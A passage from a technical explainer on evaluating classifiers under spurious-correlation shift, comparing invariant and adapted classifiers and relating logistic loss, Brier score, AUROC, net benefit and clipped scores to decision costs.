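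When pure spuriousness does not hold, an invariant classifier can discard information that is useful on every target. In an example from Sun and colleagues, X is 1 if Y or V is 1, and 0 otherwise. An invariant classifier would have to ignore X, even though X = 0 proves that Y = 0.

Sun and colleagues do not dispute the worst-case result, but they argue that V carries usable information once the target's P(Y,V) can be estimated. The worst-case result applies to a single classifier chosen before anything is known about the target, whereas adaptation chooses a different classifier for each target. With correct shares, adapted M never has a logistic loss above 0.500, so it has the same worst case as C and does better at every other ρ. Adaptation requires a representative batch of target data before the predictions are needed, and a stable P(X|Y,V). If either is doubtful, C is preferable because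 of its guarantee.

The argument for invariance also weakens when V causes Y. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high body mass index, which can thicken the heart muscle. If the target population is heavier, P(V) and P(Y) change but P(Y|V) does not. A classifier that receives both X and V then needs no adaptation.

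Blaas and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the source distribution with the best possible classifier for each target distribution. This separates the harm done by the shift from a change in how hard the problem is. In one simulation, the source-trained classifier with access to V matched the best possible AUROC and accuracy on every target. A source-trained classifier without V did worse than chance under the largest shifts, and an invariant classifier was not robust either. On real heart recordings, with age as V, adding V helped much less. When the association was spurious, the invariant classifier was slightly more robust than the ordinary one, and adding V could do harm.

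#### When better averages are not enough

Adaptation improves average performance on the target distribution but sometimes reduces accuracy on a rare combination of bird and background. At ρ = 0.1, adapted M is right 90% of the time but misclassifies every waterbird on water, because only a tenth of the birds on water are waterbirds. C classifies 80% of the waterbirds on water correctly.

Something similar happened on the CelebA faces, where the label is whether the person has blond hair and V is the person's sex. For the models that Sun and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy, adaptation raised accuracy on people without blond hair to about 98%, but lowered it from 96% to 81% on blond women and from 85% to 51% on blond men. The three measures might not reveal such a loss when computed over the whole test set.

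Using V may also be unacceptable even if it improves the scores. An adapted medical classifier can assign different probabilities of disease to a man and a woman with the same signs because of their sex. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that equal-treatment rules may discourage or forbid this, and that any claimed social benefit needs evidence.

Some fairness requirements are a reason not to adapt the classifier. Equalised odds requires equal true and false positive rates in every group. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if a fixed classifier satisfies equalised odds on the source, it still does after P(Y|V) changes. C satisfies it at every ρ, while adapted M at ρ = 0.1 identifies every waterbird on land and none on water. Where equalised odds is required, the relevant comparison is between classifiers that satisfy it, even if adapted M has a better logistic loss, Brier score and AUROC.

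## What proper scoring rules imply for the choice of measure

People usually use a classifier's probabilities to make decisions, such as which bird photographs to send to a waterbird specialist. In the theory of proper scoring rules, logistic loss and the Brier score both add up the losses from wrong decisions, and differ only in how much weight they give each decision. AUROC can be interpreted in a similar way, but its weights depend on the classifier.

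### A proper score is a weighted sum of decision costs

Suppose that sending the specialist a landbird costs c and failing to send a waterbird costs 1−c, where c is between 0 and 1. If a photograph shows a waterbird with probability q, sending it costs c(1−q) on average and not sending it costs (1−c)q. Sending is cheaper when q is above c, so a user who trusts the classifier sends every photograph with an output p of at least c. At c = 0.5 the two mistakes cost the same. At c = 0.05 a missed waterbird costs 19 times as much as a wasted referral. The average cost per photograph is

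R(c) = c · P(Y=0, p ≥ c) + (1−c) · P(Y=1, p < c)

At ρ = 0.5, the toy classifiers have these costs:

| Threshold c | C | O | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

At c = 0.05, even C's lower output of 0.2 is above the threshold, so a user of C sends every photograph and misses no waterbirds. O's lower output of 0.01 is below it, so a user of O holds back half of the photographs, a fifth of which show waterbirds.

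To get from these costs to a score, let S₁(p) be a smooth proper score's loss when the bird is a waterbird and S₀(p) its loss when it is a landbird. The expected loss qS₁(p) + (1−q)S₀(p) is lowest at p = q, so its derivative is zero there:

qS₁′(q) + (1−q)S₀′(q) = 0

It follows that −S₁′(q)/(1−q) and S₀′(q)/q are equal. Call their common value w(q). The derivative of the expected loss at any p is then (p−q)w(p), and w cannot be negative, or moving away from the truth would lower the loss. If a certain and correct forecast has zero loss, integrating gives

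S₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1−c) w(c) dc

S₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ c · w(c) dc

The integral for a waterbird covers the thresholds above p, which are exactly those at which the user would fail to send it, at a cost of 1−c each. The integral for a landbird covers the thresholds at which the user would wrongly send it. Averaging over the test set gives

expected score = ∫₀¹ R(c) w(c) dc

This is the Schervish representation. Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the integral to Shuford and colleagues (1966), and its interpretation as a mixture of decision problems to Schervish (1989).

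The derivatives used earlier to show that the two losses are proper also reveal their weights. The Brier score's derivative is 2(p−q), so w(c) = 2. The derivative of logistic loss is (p−q)/(p(1−p)), so w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)). Putting these weights back into the integrals returns the original scores:

| | Loss for a waterbird | Loss for a landbird |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | ∫ₚ¹ 2(1−c) dc = (1−p)² | ∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p² |
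| Logistic loss | ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −ln p | ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1−c) = −ln(1−p) |

The Brier score is therefore twice the plain average of R(c). For C, this average is 0.08 and the Brier score is 0.160. The main text of *A Consequentialist Critique* leaves out the factor of 2, but the proof in its appendix includes it.

#### Which decisions count most

The Brier score gives equal weight to equal ranges of c, whereas logistic loss gives equal weight to equal ranges of the log-odds of c, which puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Under logistic loss, thresholds between 0.1% and 1% count as much as thresholds between 1% and about 9%, whereas under the Brier score the higher range counts about nine times as much. These weights also explain the infinite penalty that logistic loss gives for an output of zero. A user who trusts that output would not send the photograph at any threshold above zero, and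 the total weight on thresholds near zero is infinite.

This explains why, at ρ = 0.5, O has the better Brier score but M has the better logistic loss. O leads to better decisions at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, and M at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.99. O's range covers 0.60 of the probability scale and M's two ranges cover 0.38, but on the log-odds scale O's covers 2.8 units and M's cover 6.4. The Brier score therefore suits a user for whom false positives and false negatives are about equally bad, and logistic loss suits one for whom one kind of error may be much worse than the other.

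### The costs and class balances behind AUROC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, found a cost interpretation for AUROC too. As Flores, Schiff and colleagues present it, a calibrated classifier has

AUROC = 1 − E[R(s)] / (2π(1−π))

where π is P(Y=1) and s is the classifier's score for a randomly chosen example. The scores serve as the thresholds. For C they are 0.2 and 0.8, R is 0.1 at both, and the formula gives 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, as it should.

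Hand objects that the weight AUROC gives each cost depends on the classifier's own scores. On the source, M's AUROC puts 74% of the weight on thresholds of 0.027 and 0.973, while C's puts all of it on 0.2 and 0.8. But the cost of missing a waterbird, or a cancer in medicine, doesn't depend on which classifier the user chooses.

Hand's formula assumes that the user picks the best threshold for each cost. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *A unified view of performance metrics*, showed that the interpretation changes if the user picks thresholds in another way. Flores, Smith and colleagues mention one of these alternatives, in which the user acts on a fixed share of examples and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A short calculation then gives

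average accuracy = ½ + π(1−π)(2·AUROC − 1)

With balanced classes this is 0.25 + AUROC/2, or 65% for C and 57.5% for M at ρ = 0.5. The weights no longer depend on the classifier, and the classifier need not be calibrated. So AUROC can be a coherent average, but few users are equally likely to act on 1% and 99% of cases. Flores, Smith and colleagues give the example of a clinic that has ten doses of penicillin and so can treat only a few patients.

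#### AUROC as accuracy averaged over class balances

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* also interprets AUROC in terms of plain label shift. It starts with a calibrated classifier and a balanced test set, draws one of the classifier's scores t at random, and changes the share of positives to 1−t. It then corrects the outputs for the new share and measures accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. According to its theorem, AUROC is half the average accuracy over all such draws.

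The constant of ½ in the theorem is wrong and should be 1. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 at every class balance, so the theorem would imply an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. Classifier C is 80% accurate at both of its class balances, 20% and 80%, and its AUROC is 0.8, but the theorem would imply 0.4. Two steps in the proof drop factors of 4 and ½, which together account for the missing factor of 2. The revision of 30 June 2025 still has the error.

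With the right constant, the theorem usefully restates Hand's result. A cost of c with balanced classes leads to the same decisions as equal costs with a share of positives of 1−c. Flores, Smith and colleagues accept that Hand's objection still applies, because each classifier's accuracy is averaged over a different set of class balances.

Both results require calibration, which M loses when P(Y|V) changes. Applied to M's outputs at ρ = 0.5, Hand's formula gives 0.776, but M's AUROC is 0.650. AUROC is still the probability of ranking a pair correctly, but it can no longer be interpreted as a cost in this way.

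### Averaging over a plausible range

If the costs or class balances that matter lie within known limits, a score can leave out the rest. Flores, Smith and colleagues ask the user for the lowest and highest plausible share of positives, a and b, and average accuracy between them. They space the shares evenly in log-odds because the frequency of a disease can differ by orders of magnitude between populations. For equal costs the calculation has three steps:

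1. Weight the test set so that the two classes count equally, and correct the outputs for this change.
2. Clip both the outputs and the true labels to the range from 1−b to 1−a.
3. Subtract the clipped labels' logistic loss from the clipped outputs' logistic loss, double the difference, and divide by the length of the range in log-odds.

The result is the average error rate. For a range of 20% to 80%, clipping changes O's outputs from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.2, which makes O identical to C, so both have an average accuracy of 80%. For a range of 1% to 99%, C's average accuracy is 89.3% and O's is still 80%. O's overconfidence makes it less accurate than C only when one class is rare enough that the user should predict the common class for every photograph.

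Flores, Smith and colleagues also give a version for unequal costs, but the constant in their main theorem is twice too large. With equal costs, the theorem would give a perfect classifier an average accuracy of 200%. Some formulas in the appendix also have the wrong sign. Anyone who implements these scores should test the code on a perfect classifier first.

Their example is the intensive-care predictions mentioned earlier, from the APACHE IV severity score. Like AUROC, accuracy was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But when they compared the two groups at the same death rates, accuracy was lower for African American patients throughout the range, so the apparent advantage came entirely from the groups' different death rates. They then split the remaining gap into calibration and refinement, which they call sharpness. The predictions were sharper for African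 American patients, but worse calibration more than cancelled this out.

Both parts of the gap are in the same units, so we can compare their sizes, which we cannot do with AUROC and a calibration error. The example is weak evidence about APACHE IV, because the gap between the groups lies well within the 95% confidence interval and the predictions are about equally good for both groups on the full dataset.

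#### The objection from clinical usefulness

Assel and colleagues (2017) put their objection in the title of their article, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests or prediction models*. As Flores, Schiff and colleagues describe it, the argument is that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might act at a risk of 5%, 10% or 20%, but never wait for 90%. Assel and colleagues prefer net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus a penalty for false positives:

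net benefit = P(Y=1, p ≥ c) − P(Y=0, p ≥ c) · c/(1−c)

Decision curve analysis plots this quantity against c.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues reply that net benefit belongs to the same family as the Brier score, since it equals π − R(c)/(1−c). They take the objection as a reason to narrow the range of thresholds rather than give up proper scores. Their clipped Brier score is the Brier score of the outputs after clipping to the range from a to b, minus the Brier score of the labels clipped the same way. Dividing this difference by 2(b−a) gives the average of R(c) between a and b. When they repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues, the clipped score ranked the tests much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

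The toy classifiers support the objection. At ρ = 0.5, O has a much better Brier score than M, but M is better for a user whose plausible thresholds run from 5% to 20%. Over that range, the average costs are 0.063 for C, 0.081 for M and 0.100 for O. M beats O here even though its decisions at a threshold of 50% follow the background alone. At the lower thresholds, M holds back only the photographs in which both the bird's appearance and the background suggest a landbird, so it misses half as many waterbirds as O.

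A similar reversal appears in the comparison of breast cancer models mentioned earlier. Guidelines disagree about the risk at which a woman should take the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposed thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues also tested an XGBoost model modified for a threshold of 2%, alongside the ordinary XGBoost model and the two logistic regressions:

| Score | Modified XGBoost | Other three models |
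|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, all thresholds | 0.193 | 0.155–0.156 |
| Brier score, all thresholds | 0.0415 | 0.0263 |
| Logistic loss, 1.66%–3% | 0.0123 | 0.0153 |
| Brier score, 1.66%–3% | 0.000545 | 0.000662 |

The modified model performs worst over the full range but best within the clinical range. This ranking reportedly holds under moderate changes to the limits. The result comes from one dataset and one model built for the clinical range, so it shows that the choice of range can matter, but not how often.

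A clipped score can't distinguish between two outputs that are both below a or both above b. If the user's costs later imply a threshold outside that range, the score won't have measured how well the classifier performs there.

### Why these averages do not cover a change in P(Y|V)

All of these results assume that the distribution of scores within each class is fixed. Varying the cost c changes the decisions made about the same photographs. Varying P(Y) changes how much waterbirds count relative to landbirds, but not the mix of photographs within each class. Changing P(Y|V) with P(Y) fixed alters that mix. M gives its top score of 0.973 to 72% of waterbirds at ρ = 0.9 but to only 8% at ρ = 0.1, and reweighting the two classes cannot reproduce this change.

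A score that averages over class balances can therefore look like a test of robustness and still favour the shortcut. These are the average accuracies for shares of waterbirds between 20% and 80%, calculated with the bounded score:

| Classifier | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90.6% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| C | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

On source data, M is at least as good as C for every class balance and every weighting of the two types of error, because M outputs the true probability given more information. Every bounded score computed at ρ = 0.9 will therefore rank M at least as high as C, whatever limits the user chooses. Flores, Schiff and colleagues assume that the class balance stays fixed, and leave shifts in deployment to future work. Flores, Smith and colleagues assume plain label shift in their method.

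Propriety is defined for one distribution at a time, so it does not determine which distributions a robust classifier should handle or how to trade one off against another. Under any proper scoring rule, M has the best expected score at ρ = 0.9 and C has the best at ρ = 0.5, because each gives the true probabilities for that distribution. Calibration is also defined for one distribution at a time, and Moreo notes that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated across different distributions.

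That takes a separate decision about P(V|Y). Suppose a user expects ρ to be somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 but can't adapt the classifier later. The user could minimise the average logistic loss over this range or the worst loss within it. Here are both figures for M, for two versions of M adapted in advance to a lower ρ, and for C:

| Classifier | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.488 | 0.723 |
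| M adapted to ρ = 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.524 |
| M adapted to ρ = 0.6 | 0.448 | 0.487 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If every ρ in the range is equally likely, the average loss equals the loss at ρ = 0.75, so the version adapted to 0.75 has the lowest possible average loss, but its worst-case loss is higher than C's. The version adapted to 0.6 has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and it also has a lower average loss than C. C is best on neither criterion because it ignores the background, which is at least slightly informative throughout this range. If the range extended down to ρ = 0.5, C would have the lowest worst-case loss.

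The user therefore chooses both a scoring rule, which sets the weight on each decision, and an average or worst case, which sets the weight on each test distribution. Averaging a strictly proper score over ρ gives a score that is strictly proper for the mixture of the test distributions. Using the worst case instead of a simple average usually gives a more cautious classifier.

### Matching the measure to the use

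Flores, Schiff and colleagues choose a measure by asking two questions: whether a fixed quota ties the decisions together, and whether the user knows the threshold in advance. Their answers, with a row added for probabilities that other people will use, are:

| Use | Measure |
|---|---|
| Fill a quota of known size | Share of true positives among the top K |
| Fill a quota of unknown size | AUROC |
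| Decide each case at a known threshold | Net benefit, or the cost R(c) |
| Decide each case at a threshold within a known range | Clipped Brier score or clipped logistic loss |
| Pass probabilities on to people with unknown costs | Brier score or logistic loss over all thresholds |

With a quota, only the ranking matters, so O is as good as C. However, the classifier with the higher AUROC is not always more useful for a known quota. Suppose the specialist can look at 250 of 1,000 photographs at ρ = 0.5. M's top 250 include 200 waterbirds, and so do 250 photographs drawn at random from those with C's higher score. The two classifiers are equally useful for this quota, although M's AUROC is 0.650 and C's is 0.800. If the specialist can look at 500, M finds 250 waterbirds and C finds 400.

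If the threshold is known, a user only needs the probabilities to be on the correct side of it. Accuracy is the special case c = 0.5 and equals 1 − 2R(0.5). It is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. At c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, O's expected loss is four times C's, but both are 80% accurate at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Researchers often report measures that don't fit these uses. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT used accuracy. AUROC was the most common choice at the health conference CHIL. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. The published error bars cover sampling error but not mistakes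 by the language model. Accuracy was used so much more often than proper scoring rules that a fair number of such mistakes wouldn't close the gap, but the survey can't show which measure each paper should have used.

No single number serves every reader of a medical study. From 32 measures, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. A study of changes in P(Y|V) would need to report each of these at several strengths of the association, because a decision curve drawn on the source would favour M.

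Choosing a measure is hardest when the probabilities go to other people, because the developer does not know what decisions they will inform. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) argues that many common measures of uncertainty either fit ordinary decision problems badly or imply strange beliefs about which decisions people face. The Brier score's weight of 2 and logistic loss's weight of 1/(c(1−c)) imply beliefs of this kind. A developer who expects recipients to act on risks of one in a thousand has reason to prefer logistic loss, while one who expects thresholds near 0.5 has reason to prefer the Brier score. At ρ = 0.5, the choice of measure determines whether recipients get O or M.
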